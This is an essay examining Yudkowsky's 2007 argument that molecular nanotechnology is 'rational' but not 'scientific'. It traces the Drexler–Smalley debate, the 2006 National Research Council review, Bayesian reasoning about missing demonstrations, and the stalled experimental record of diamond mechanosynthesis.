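# Yudkowsky's "Is Molecular Nanotechnology 'Scientific'?" and reasoning about technologies not yet built

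## The dispute over molecular machines before 2007

*Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias in August 2007. Yudkowsky asked whether a person can reasonably believe that a machine is possible before anyone has built one, and whether such a belief belongs to science. His example was molecular nanotechnology, which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler had been proposing since 1981. Drexler's machines would build products by placing reactive molecules with atomic precision. By 2007 chemists, journalists and a committee advising the US government had commented on the proposal, though they were not all addressing the same question.

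### From positioned molecules to the nanofactory

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid or gas and collide at random. A chemist chooses ingredients, temperatures and catalysts that favor the useful collisions, but does not steer individual molecules. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler suggested steering them. In a 2003 open letter, he restated the aim as building complex structures "by mechanically positioning reactive molecules, not by manipulating individual atoms". This approach, in which a mechanical device brings the reacting molecules together, is called mechanosynthesis.

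Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, reproduced one such step as Drexler conceived it. A tool carries a small reactive carbon fragment to a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the fragment inserts. A double bond still joins the fragment to the tool. Twisting the tool 90 degrees breaks one half of that bond, and pulling breaks the other half, leaving the carbon on the workpiece.

In *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book for general readers, Drexler proposed a general-purpose machine, the assembler, that would use this chemistry. A computer would direct its robotic arm, and it could build a very wide range of things, including more assemblers. Drexler expected such machines to make manufacturing precise and clean, prolong life enormously and open up the solar system. He also devoted a chapter, "Engines of Destruction", to the threat from machines that copy themselves, and that threat is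 much of the reason the later dispute became so heated.

Drexler made the technical case in 1992 in *Nanosystems*, which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Many of the parts it describes are diamondoid, meaning that they are stiff, diamond-like networks of strongly bonded carbon atoms. Stiffness matters because heat makes everything at this scale shake, and a floppy arm would miss its target. Drexler calculated from the standard theory of reaction rates that well-chosen reactions under positional control could run at megahertz frequencies, about as reliably as the digital switches in a computer. He also argued that a part moving at the usual speed over a millionth of the usual distance can repeat its motion a million times as often, so a factory of such parts should produce far more per kilogram of machinery.

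That factory, the nanofactory, is the mature form of the proposal and would fit on a desktop. Its smallest devices would bond molecules into tiny parts, larger devices would join those into bigger parts, and conveyors would carry the work between stages until the product was large enough to hold. The products could include more nanofactories. Drexler did not think anyone could build a nanofactory directly. He proposed starting with molecules that assemble themselves in solution, using these to gain a little positional control, and then using that control to make better tools.

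### Fingers, water and a short list

Chemists objected to Drexler's ideas long before 2003. Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, collected several of their objections in *Whole Earth Review*, and Drexler answered in the same issue. Robert Silbey (spelled "Silby" there), a chemist at MIT, complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts although they bend and vibrate. Drexler replied that all machine parts bend and vibrate, and that he had calculated how much. Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, said that some of the structures in Drexler's designs could not exist because they contained a ring of four carbon atoms. The best-known ring of that type starts reacting with others like it at 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler pointed out that this reaction needs two rings to meet, which the surrounding machine would prevent. Drexler reported that Danheiser agreed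 after they discussed it.

Garfinkel also objected that a lone atom would stick to the robot arm that picked it up. Drexler answered that assemblers would generally not handle lone atoms, though he admitted that he had "sometimes used language that may suggest literal atom-by-atom construction".

Richard Smalley raised the sticking problem again in 2001, with far more authority. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* he argued that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it, which takes many manipulating "fingers". The fingers are also made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and they would be too sticky to let go of what they hold. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", in a passage that the Foresight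 Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later quoted.

Drexler replied to this in an open letter, which became the first of four letters that *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed in December 2003. He called the fingers a straw man, because enzymes position reactive molecules without them, as do ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in living cells, and his assemblers would not need them either.

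Smalley took this as agreement that fingers cannot work and turned to the enzymes. He conceded that a machine containing something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would replace a damaged one. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot make anything that water would spoil, and that living things build nothing like a crystal of silicon, steel or titanium. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley said, he was relying on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to describe it.

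Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. It would control reactions by positioning molecules, instead of using enzymes and solvents as a cell does. A machine could hold two molecules in the best alignment while they collide repeatedly, and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent. The machine would not need fingers to hold individual atoms, because the atoms would already be bonded to their neighbors. If an arrangement gave the wrong product, the designer could change the arrangement or choose another product.

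In his closing letter, Smalley attacked that last concession. He wrote that two molecules pushed together will react, but mostly in unwanted ways, because many atoms move at once during a reaction and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions and products that would work reliably could be "anything but a very, very short list". Real control, he argued, would require something much like an enzyme, and an enzyme needs a liquid. He then turned from chemistry to a personal accusation, writing, "You and people around you have scared our children."

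The dispute depends on how long the list of dependable reactions is, and neither man said. Smalley named no particular reaction that had to fail, and Drexler referred readers to *Nanosystems*. Even a short list might not be fatal. In 1990 Drexler had argued that a limited set of tools can make a great variety of products through long sequences of simple steps, so a few dependable reactions might be enough if they were the right ones, such as those that add carbon to diamond. Garfinkel thought this argument only restated the question. The answer has to come from chemistry. Smalley, like Drexler, argued from what chemists knew about reactions, not from the fact that nobody had seen a nanofactory.

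### The charge of being unscientific

In 2007 Yudkowsky set out to answer a cruder complaint, that molecular nanotechnology is pseudoscience because no experiment has verified it. One reader of *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* searched Google for "nanotech is pseudoscience", found no results, and worried that a made-up attack would discredit the real, technical criticisms. Another reader did call Drexler's work "pseudoscientific speculation", on the ground that he extended scaling laws into a range that no experiment had yet measured.

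Earlier critics came close to calling molecular nanotechnology unscientific but didn't quite say so. James Nowick, who was finishing a doctorate in organic chemistry at MIT, told Garfinkel that a chemist cannot simply publish a prediction: "You really have to have scientific results." Other scientists declined to talk to Garfinkel because they saw the dispute as "science fiction masquerading as scientific controversy".

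The best-known attack was *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996), a news story in *Scientific American*. Stix quoted at length from the physicist Richard Feynman on "cargo cult science", Feynman's term for work that copies the outward forms of research but lacks its substance, and used the passage against nanotechnology. Feynman's son Carl, a computer scientist, protested in a letter in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* (1996). He understood the charge to be that Drexler's side analyzed devices nobody had built, and he thought it as absurd as calling astronautics a cargo cult before Sputnik. This is an opponent's reading of Stix, on a website that Drexler's allies ran. Harper, in *Cargo Cult Science*, an undated blog post, used the same label and wrote that the idea had "no scientific credibility these days", but the reasons Harper gave were thin publication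 records and cult-like loyalty. Critics did demand results and express contempt, but it is harder to find one in print who called the work pseudoscience simply because the devices had not been seen.

### Exploratory engineering

Drexler began his answer to Nowick by conceding, in the 1990 debate, that nanotechnology "is not a branch of science". He considered it engineering on paper and called the method exploratory engineering. His model was the British Interplanetary Society, whose members used feasibility studies in the 1930s to argue that a rocket could reach the Moon.

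The engineer must use only established physical laws, and must either avoid questions that science has not settled or pick designs that would work whatever the answers are. Phoenix's 2004 essay *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* quotes a further rule, from an appendix to *Nanosystems*, which rejects any device that needs a material stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. Because nobody can test the designs yet, the method requires wide safety margins. The resulting claim is only a lower bound, that some device at least this good is physically possible. Drexler did not expect anyone to build the designs he drew, since engineers with the tools to build them would also have better designs.

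Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group sympathetic to Drexler, used the essay to explain why scientists and Drexler's supporters kept talking past each other. He argued that scientists test theories, engineers apply the theories that have proved reliable, and exploratory engineering falls in between. A scientist can check it for misused physics, but science has no procedure for accepting an application that nobody has tried. Drexler's side had therefore been half wrong to spend twenty years asking scientists to criticize the work or accept it. Phoenix concluded that a scientist who finds no specific error should say "I don't know" and wait.

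That seems right. But Phoenix was too quick to dismiss every scientific objection he had heard as opinion or hand-waving, only months after the exchange with Smalley. Smalley did not prove an error, but he indicated where one might be, in the many atomic movements that a robot arm leaves uncontrolled.

The modest conclusion is also hard to refute. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. "Every diamondoid gear jams" meets this standard, because a single turning gear would refute it. "Some design for a nanofactory would work" does poorly, because the failure of one design doesn't show that the others would fail. Garfinkel complained in 1990 that if he ever convinced Drexler of a mistake, Drexler could simply offer another arrangement of atoms and ask, "Well, how about this one?" The particular claims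 that support the conclusion are easier to test, since an experiment could show that a calculated reaction rate is wrong or that a given ring falls apart.

### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent review, and Congress nearly ordered one. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, reported in 2004 that a draft of the federal nanotechnology bill called for a study of "molecular manufacturing". An industry group lobbied to drop that study. The final law required only a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into an ordered structure, as water does when it freezes. The new study's question was easy to answer because self-assembly already worked.

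The committee that took up the task chose to consider the harder question as well, and its findings appear in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a longer review. The committee did not declare Drexler's machines impossible. It even mentioned a counterexample to Smalley's rule about water, the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which does not operate in a watery environment. But it doubted theorists' calculations of such a factory's range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency, because nobody could reliably predict what a real factory would attain. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once it existed, but not how to make it.

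Even a process that misplaces only one part in a million would leave about a thousand mistakes in a product with a billion parts, and the factory would have to correct or tolerate every one.

Experiments had tested only a small part of the idea. Researchers using scanning tunneling microscopes, which move a very sharp tip across a surface, had carried out each step of a simple organic reaction and removed chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon. The committee found the larger idea hard to judge for "lack of experimental demonstrations of many of the key underlying concepts". It recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations tied to the theoretical models, and some laboratories have since tried to do so. It placed Drexler's work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering, along with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket.

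People still had to decide how much to believe before the experiments came in, and they could do so by a looser standard than scientific proof. Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace's *Rational Evidence* defines rational evidence as any observation that is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. Its strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds.

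Suppose a chemist gives odds of 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance, that a certain tool can place carbon reliably, and a simulation then shows the tool succeeding. Suppose also, with invented figures, that such simulations show success for 80 percent of the reactions that work and 10 percent of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, so the new odds are 8 to 4, which is 2 to 1, or about 67 percent. If the simulations instead showed success for 40 percent of the reactions that fail, the ratio would be only 2 and the odds would rise to just 1 to 2. The committee's doubts about prediction are likewise a reason to use a smaller ratio, but the calculations would provide no evidence only if the ratio fell to 1.

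## The argument of August 2007

Yudkowsky published *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* on August 20, 2007, and told readers to start with his post from the day before, *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007). In that post he explained how a person can be right to believe something that a court or a scientific journal would be right to reject.

### A tip, a pair of socks and a sunrise

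Suppose a police commissioner tells a friend in confidence that a man named Wulky Wilkinsen runs the city's organized crime. The friend would be foolish to insult Wilkinsen, so the tip must be strong rational evidence. A court still won't jail Wilkinsen on the tip alone, and Yudkowsky thought this a sensible rule. If courts accepted a commissioner's bare word, they might catch many real crime bosses at first. But the power to jail people this way attracts corrupt people, the real bosses would hide better, and more and more of the prisoners would be innocent.

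One reader pointed out that the commissioner's tip is believable partly because courts ignore it, since a commissioner whose word could jail people would have more reason to lie. Another answered that a commissioner who lies in court risks a perjury charge. On either argument, a rule about what courts accept as evidence can change how reliable that evidence is.

Science has rules beyond those for reasonable belief or court testimony. Yudkowsky wrote that he was wearing white socks at 8:33 p.m. on August 18, 2007. His readers could reasonably believe him, and he could have sworn to it in court, but none of them could run an experiment to check. He thought science consists of generalizations that anyone can test again without trusting an authority, and he called the beliefs that meet its special standards the "protected belief pool". The existence of Alexander the Great is outside the pool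 because historians have to rely on writers such as Plutarch.

Yudkowsky was nearly certain that the Sun would rise on September 18, 2007, and the prediction came from models of the solar system that anyone can test. He still would not call it a scientific belief. He argued that scientists often try out an accepted theory in a new setting, and that they would have no reason to run the experiment if they already had a scientific belief about the result. He preferred to speak of the theory's prediction. A later reader objected that scientific beliefs can be wrong, and that they grow stronger only through experiments that could have refuted them. That is closer to how most people use the word "scientific". Under Yudkowsky's usage, calling nanotechnology "not scientific" doesn't indicate how likely it is, because the label covers both a sunrise that nobody doubts and a nanofactory that many chemists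 doubted.

Yudkowsky considered the standards of science practical choices, like the custom of publishing a result if pure chance would produce one as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. He did not claim to have found the true definition of science. In a comment he added that rational evidence, which he also called Bayesian evidence, is objective and limits what those standards can be. The commissioner's tip is still informative if a court refuses to hear it. The claim of objectivity works well for such tips, because someone could count how often commissioners' past tips were right. Nobody has a similar record for nanofactory proposals, so two careful people could choose different likelihood ratios for Drexler's calculations, and neither could easily show the other to be wrong.

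### The argument in steps

The nanotechnology post is under a thousand words long, and its argument runs as follows.

1. Some people call molecular nanotechnology pseudoscience because nobody has ever seen a nanofactory.
2. Drexler would probably reply that he extrapolates from standard physics. Anyone who insists that the atoms in a simulated gear would really behave differently must either know of a flaw in the simulation or be inventing new laws of physics.
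3. "No one has ever seen a non-biological nanomachine" is a surface generalization, a verbal summary of what people happen to have observed. The physical models behind the gear simulation are deep generalizations, meaning quantitative laws about underlying causes. Deep generalizations take precedence. "Flying machines crash" was a surface generalization too, and the Wright brothers' airplane flew.
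4. Even so, nobody has calculated, atom by atom, how a whole nanofactory would come together and behave. The case for one rests on qualitative, abstract reasoning, which sometimes goes wrong even when it starts from the best theories. The claim therefore stays out of the protected belief pool until someone builds a nanofactory.
5. A person who declares on a whim that nanomachines are impossible is irrational, because the declaration contradicts the best extrapolation from current science for no reason. A person who looks for a hidden flaw in Drexler's reasoning, using known physics, is doing something legitimate.
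6. "Diamondoid nanosystems are possible" is therefore a best guess. It is neither science nor pseudoscience. "It is merely rational."

Yudkowsky admitted that his sympathies were with Drexler, partly because critics could use the same complaint against his own field, artificial intelligence.

The charge of irrationality applies more narrowly than it seems to. Yudkowsky compared the whimsical denier to someone who asserts that the Sun will not rise tomorrow. But quantitative models with an unbroken record predict the sunrise, and he had just described the case for nanofactories as fallible and qualitative. A chemist could also doubt nanofactories without denying them, for example by giving them a 10 percent chance. Smalley's objections were not whimsical either, since he argued from chemistry. Yudkowsky never said how probable his own best guess was.

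### Seen before, or open to refutation

In the post, Yudkowsky argues against the demand that nobody believe in a machine until someone has seen one. He never mentions falsifiability, Popper's demand that a claim rule out some possible observation. A claim can meet either demand while failing the other.

*The Molecular Dynamics of Carbon Nanotube Gears in He and Ne Atomspheres*, a conference abstract from NASA's Ames Research Center, reports that simulated gears made of carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon, worked well in a vacuum below 1,000 kelvin (about 730 degrees Celsius). The gears existed only in a computer, so the claim fails the demand for prior observation. But it is still falsifiable, because someone could build such a gear and run it at 500 kelvin, and it might slip or fall apart.

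The claim "a powered airplane can fly" is the opposite case. Millions of people have seen it happen, but no series of crashes could have refuted it, because the next design might have worked. In 1902, the claim "all powered flying machines crash" met both demands, because people had watched the crashes and a single flight would have refuted it, as one did the following year.

"Someone can build a nanofactory" has the same logical form as the claim about the airplane, so failed designs can't refute it. A general argument from physics still could, just as the conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine without anyone having to test them all. One of Yudkowsky's readers, looking for such an argument, said that proteins, the molecular machines that already exist, are unreliable and work only on average. The reader asked whether anyone had checked if thermal noise or some subtle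 law about reversibility makes the machines in *Engines of Creation* impossible.

Even a complete answer to the people who want to see a nanofactory first would not meet Popper's demand that a claim be falsifiable. The story of the Wright brothers does not answer a critic who asks Drexler's supporters what would change their minds, because that critic is not asking to see the machine. The idea of rational evidence provides part of an answer, since failures can make a claim less likely without ruling it out. But that works only if the supporters say in advance which failures would count.

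### What the Wright brothers could calculate

Yudkowsky wrote that a theory of aerodynamics precise enough to calculate how earlier machines had crashed would also predict that the Wright Flyer would fly, "and how high, at what speed". The conditional is reasonable, but the brothers had no such theory when they started, and the formula they did have misled them.

The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* gives the formula that designers accepted at the time:

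L = C<sub>L</sub> × K × S × V²

Here L is the lift, S is the area of the wing and V is the speed of the air. C<sub>L</sub>, the lift coefficient, came from the tables of the glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. K, a coefficient for air pressure, was named after John Smeaton. People had found both coefficients by measurement, so the formula was only as accurate as their measurements.

The Wrights used it to design their 1901 glider. According to NASA, the glider should have lifted its own 100 pounds plus a 150-pound pilot in a 15-mile-per-hour wind, with the wing tilted at 5 degrees, but it barely lifted itself, and only at a much steeper angle. NASA also reports that the brothers measured a third of the lift that Lilienthal's data predicted.

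The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and spent September to December of 1901 testing model wings in it. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 models, each of which had to be tested at 45 angles. The brothers were surprised to find that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct and that Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. The usual value was 0.005, but their data indicated about 0.0033, very close to the modern 0.00326. Lift is proportional to the coefficient, so this correction cuts the predicted lift by about a third. The glider had fallen short by two thirds, so something else was also wrong. The brothers also found that the curve of Lilienthal's wings was inefficient. They used the new data to design the 1902 glider and the propellers of the 1903 airplane. By Benson's account, the 1902 glider overcame the earlier problems.

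By 1903 the Wrights could predict the lift of a wing that resembled the ones they had tested. They did so by multiplying measured coefficients, which is far from deriving a flight from the laws of physics. They had also compared their tables with real flights, which nobody had done before, according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, a website about their work.

This history supports half of Yudkowsky's argument. Earlier crashes were a poor guide to what a better design could do, and they weren't the whole record, since gliders flew and the Wrights' own often covered up to 300 feet. But he treated "quantitative" and "deep" as if they went together, and the lift formula was quantitative without being deep. It summarized measurements, one of them inaccurately. Someone who trusted the formula in the summer of 1901, despite seeing that gliders repeatedly performed worse than their builders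 expected, would have been wrong.

One commenter, whom other readers addressed as Stuart, suggested using the comparison more carefully by asking whether something like the proposed technology already exists, whether anyone understands it, and whether current technology can approach the goal without new concepts. On these questions, nanotechnology did about as well as flight in 1900, because enzymes exist and chemists partly understand them. The questions seem more useful than a rule that deep laws beat surface ones, since they measure how far a proposal is from things that already work. The answers still depend on judgment. Stuart compared artificial intelligence to flight in the year 1200, then retracted the comparison years later.

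### From one gear to a factory

Smeaton's coefficient also shows that a prediction can fail without a known flaw in the simulation or new laws of physics, the two options Yudkowsky imagined Drexler offering his critics. The Wright brothers did the multiplication correctly, but their 1901 glider failed to lift a pilot because they had unknowingly put a wrong number into the formula.

Simulations of molecular gears contain numbers of the same sort. The program calculates the force on each atom, moves every atom a tiny distance, and repeats this many thousands of times. Calculating the forces from quantum mechanics would take far too long for a large gear, so the program uses a force field, a set of simpler formulas that approximate the forces. *A primer on molecular dynamics* explains that the people who develop force fields replace some theoretically correct values with ones that fit experiments.

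One of Yudkowsky's readers raised this problem in the comments, writing that by choosing the force field, "you can get essentially any result you want". Researchers usually tune a simulation to match a material that someone has made, but nobody had made anything like the gear, so it was not obvious what they should match. The reader exaggerated somewhat, because diamondoid parts contain the same kinds of carbon bonds as diamond and many ordinary molecules, and values that fit those substances should carry over to some extent. Experiments are needed to determine how well they carry over to strained surfaces sliding past each other at high speed.

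Counting a bad fit as a flaw in the simulation could save the choice, but Yudkowsky's wording requires the critic to *know* of the flaw. The Wrights could not have known of one until they had taken their measurements, and they were right to be suspicious sooner.

Even if the simulation of the gear is perfect, it covers very little of a factory. The Foresight Institute's *Differential gear simulated, Drexler joins Nanorex* announced the first simulation of a gear that Drexler had designed with Ralph Merkle. Mark Sims, who founded the company Nanorex, ran it for 65 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), as the gear went from rest to 60 billion turns per second. If it sped up evenly, it turned about twice. The gear was already complete when the simulation began, so the run gave no information about how a machine would make one, a gap that the National Research Council's committee had pointed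 out in 2006.

Nobody has to simulate every atom of a factory, or of a bridge, but a factory needs many things to work besides gears. Suppose, with invented figures, that it depends on twenty separate capabilities, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being achievable. The chance of achieving all twenty is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent. Proving beyond doubt that the gears work would raise this only to 0.95<sup>19</sup>, about 38 percent. This calculation may well be too pessimistic, because the real chances are not independent and a designer who fails with one approach can often try another, but it does show that proving one part works can establish little about the whole factory.

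Yudkowsky conceded most of this when he wrote that the case for the nanofactory was qualitative, but the concession weakens his rule about precedence. The precise models apply to the gear. Drexler's supporters and many of their critics relied on the abstract sort of reasoning for the step from the gear to the factory. Yudkowsky's rule ranks deep laws above surface generalizations, so it can't settle an argument in which neither side has a deep law that covers the whole factory.

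### The objections of 2007

Several people doubted that the word "scientific" was worth arguing about. In the comments on the first post, a reader whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin asked whether a paper about one particular supernova would count as science under his definition. Yudkowsky replied that the data are scientific evidence, because astronomers can use them to form generalizations. He called the fact that a certain telescope made a certain observation a historical truth, which others can't verify for themselves. He agreed that shouting "That isn't science!" had done more harm than good, and said he would rather debate openly which standards are useful than fight over a definition.

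The next day a reader wrote that the nanotechnology example showed again how talk of what is "scientific" mostly "obscures the key issues". Another disagreed, saying the example made it clear that claims about nanotechnology can be rigorous without coming from replicated experiments, so "show me a replicated experiment" is the wrong reply to them. Both had a point. The distinction helps separate what a textbook should teach from what a person may bet on. But once everyone agrees that nanofactories belong in the second group, the word "scientific" doesn't help them decide how much to bet.

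The reader whose Google search for "nanotech is pseudoscience" had found nothing made a more damaging complaint, that Yudkowsky had attacked a straw man. The reader repeatedly asked for an example of the argument Yudkowsky was criticizing. Someone eventually posted a link as an example of "what we have to deal with", but the archived discussion no longer shows where it led. Yudkowsky did say that criticism from within known physics was a different matter and open to argument, but he gave it only a few sentences near the end and spent most of the post on opponents he never named. A newcomer could easily have concluded that Drexler's critics had no better arguments.

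NE1, the reader who called Drexler's work pseudoscientific speculation, came closest to being the missing opponent. In *All of NE1's Comments + Replies*, NE1 also wrote that "the burden of proving it is science lies with the claimant", but Yudkowsky had already conceded that the nanofactory claim was not science, so he did not have to prove that it was. NE1's example of a proposal that did deserve scientific status was a paper by Kip Thorne and Vladimir Braginsky on LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory that would not make its first detection until 2015. So NE1 would accept a machine that had not yet done its job, as long as its designers extended curves that experimenters had already measured. The Wrights' trouble with Smeaton's coefficient suggests that this demand for well-tested numbers is reasonable.

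Dale Carrico, a critic of futurist enthusiasm, raised a further objection two months before Yudkowsky's post. His *Nanosantalogical Feasibility* (2007) responded to another blogger's report that Drexler had "proudly claimed" that nobody had disproved his ideas and that they were therefore feasible. Carrico, who had no link to Drexler saying this, argued that if Drexler did reason this way, he had mistaken a lack of refutation for support.

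Michael Anissimov, who defended Drexler, had asked why living organisms did not validate the idea, since Drexler was only talking about "artificial, programmable ribosomes". Carrico thought the word "artificial" hid the difficulty. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can exist, but not that people can design and control machines that would do what Drexler wanted. Carrico did concede that the analogy had some merit.

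Yudkowsky did not make the mistake that Carrico described, because he offered positive grounds for his belief by extrapolating from standard physics. But a challenge to name the flaw or stop objecting encourages people to treat the critics' silence as evidence for Drexler's claims. Silence is some evidence if capable people have searched hard for a flaw and found none. Phoenix, who was on Drexler's side, complained in 2004 that scientists were telling their students not to read the claims about molecular manufacturing, let alone investigate them. If he was right, such a search had not happened, and the lack of a refutation was very weak evidence that Drexler's machines would work.

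## Missing demonstrations as evidence, and the record of nanotechnology since 2010

By 2010 nobody had refuted or built any of Drexler's designs. Some people wanted to see a working machine before accepting the designs, and Yudkowsky had answered them in 2007 by ranking physical law above past observation. In February 2010 he tried a more formal answer on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, in the post *You're Entitled to Arguments, But Not (That Particular) Proof* and a set of appendices. He argued that a missing demonstration is sometimes not evidence.

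Yudkowsky was objecting to what he called a demand for particular proof, in which someone insists on one piece of evidence that nobody could have now even if the claim were true, and ignores the rest. His example was a person who won't accept human evolution without a film of apes turning into humans. He called this fault *logical rudeness*. LessWrong's reference page on the term explains that biologists went to a great deal of trouble to dig up fossils, and the person who insists on a videotape ignores their work.

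### The time camera

A rule of probability seems to support the demand for a film of human evolution. If seeing a piece of evidence would make a claim more likely, not seeing it must make the claim at least slightly less likely. Such a film would be excellent evidence for evolution, so its absence ought to count a little against it.

Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary time camera, which can record the distant past. If someone has such a camera and evolution happened, a film should exist, so a missing film would be strong evidence against evolution. If nobody has a camera, there will be no film whether evolution happened or not. For anyone who knows that there are no cameras,

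P(evolution | no film, no camera) = P(evolution | no camera).

This is screening off: knowing one fact (no camera) makes a second fact (no film) uninformative about the claim. The argument then needs another step, because the lack of cameras might itself count against evolution. Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should, since natural selection does not require a camera. So

P(evolution | no camera) = P(evolution).

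Suppose, with invented figures, that a person is 90 percent sure of evolution and thinks it equally likely that time cameras do or don't exist. Any camera would certainly have filmed evolution if it happened. When this person learns that there is no film, the probability of evolution falls to about 82 percent, as the odds drop from 9:1 to 4.5:1. When the person then learns that there are no time cameras, the probability returns to 90 percent, because without cameras there would be no film whether or not evolution happened.

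### From fossils to nanomachines

The appendices apply this reasoning to cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Some critics want to see a revival before they take cryonics seriously. Yudkowsky replied that a revival would probably require molecular nanotechnology, so nobody could perform one today even if the preservation is good enough. He compared these critics to a traveler who won't board an airplane until it has arrived, a comparison he credited to his friend Mike Li.

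Yudkowsky made the same complaint about people who demand a working nanomachine. Even if such machines are possible and engineers will probably develop them within some decades, nobody can expect to see one now. Supporters had provided what evidence they could. Drexler had spent about six years on *Nanosystems*, and Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology theorist, had designed and simulated molecular devices. Yudkowsky gave artificial general intelligence only a few sentences. He called it "generally insane" to demand a finished system before agreeing that its safety is worth anyone's time, but he admitted that the case was "not precisely analogous" and left the details "as an exercise to the reader".

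One reader doubted that demanding particular proof is so bad, and often asked opponents to list what would convince them. If they listed something like the time-camera film, the reader could explain why that was a bad standard. More often they asked for something that evolutionary theory itself rules out, such as a dog giving birth to a cat, which showed that they had misunderstood the theory. It is also worth asking nanotechnology's supporters what would change their minds.

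### How an absence gains weight

The second step of the argument about time cameras does not fully apply to nanomachines. Whether anyone owns a time camera is unrelated to whether evolution happened, but somebody could have built a nanomachine by now only if nanomachines are feasible. A person who already knows that humanity lacks the technology learns nothing more from the missing demonstration, but these are almost the same fact, and that fact is itself some evidence against feasibility.

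Its weight is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability of feasibility that someone would assign from the physics alone, and let *d* be the chance that a demonstration would exist by now if the technology were feasible. After taking the absence into account, the probability is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

A reader might start out thinking that molecular nanotechnology is 60 percent likely to be feasible. If a feasible technology had only a 5 percent chance of being demonstrated by now, the lack of a demonstration lowers that estimate to about 59 percent. If the chance was 50 percent, the estimate falls to about 43 percent, and if it was 90 percent, to about 13 percent. Yudkowsky's defense was therefore nearly perfect when *Nanosystems* came out in 1992, and it has weakened since, at a rate that depends on how soon advocates expected results.

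Some of them expected results very soon. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal quoted a 1999 forecast by Yudkowsky, who reported that Drexler had been giving 2015 as a ballpark figure and added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010." Yudkowsky later wrote that nobody could reasonably expect a demonstration in 2010, the year he had once named as the latest date for the technology. He had evidently dropped the forecast by then, and there is nothing wrong with dropping a bad forecast. But a missed date should make it more likely that the forecaster underestimated the work, and also more likely that the machine can't be built.

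The best defense is that hardly anyone had tried. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2010 that Drexler and Freitas had worked more or less alone and without much funding, which keeps *d* low however many years go by. It also means the attempts people did make are more informative than the number of years that have passed.

Cryonics fits the original argument better than nanomachines do, because the current lack of revival technology has little bearing on whether today's methods preserve enough of the brain. But Yudkowsky expected revival to depend on nanotechnology, so evidence against nanotechnology would count against cryonics too.

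### Putting carbon where it should go

Physicists have positioned single atoms since 1990, when an IBM team spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms with a scanning tunneling microscope. In 2003 another team moved chosen silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. A nanofactory would have to do more than this, repeatedly carrying atoms to a chosen place, bonding them there and letting go.

Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had designed gears with Drexler, led a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration that set out in the early 2000s to do this with diamond. The group's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a nanofactory that would build its products from simple molecules such as propane or acetylene. According to titotal, the group planned to demonstrate diamond mechanosynthesis, use it to build complex structures, and then run many such operations in parallel, all by 2023, with commercial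 nanofactories following by 2030. Every publication titotal checked on the group's list was theoretical or computational.

One of those papers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair bonded readily to the surface but tended to come off again when the tool pulled away, because tearing it off took less energy than leaving it behind. A tool that held the carbon with germanium atoms failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. Two respectable calculations had given nearly opposite answers about one step, and only an experiment could show which was right.

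The group had one experimental team to try it, led by Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had started out as a critic. His UK-funded project began in 2008. Moriarty told titotal that after ten months on diamond his team had "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of the surface. A microscope tip often loses its sharp end. On silicon, an experimenter can restore it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to repair the tip on a metal sample and bring it back. They later changed to silicon, where they got a tiny mechanical switch to work.

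This result is stronger evidence against the timetable than against the chemistry, since Moriarty's team never got far enough to test the carbon-placing tool. In 2023 titotal judged research on diamondoid mechanosynthesis "fairly dead", though a reader replied that at least two private companies were pursuing it. titotal also guessed that the theorists might have produced something useful to experimenters if they had studied silicon as well as diamond.

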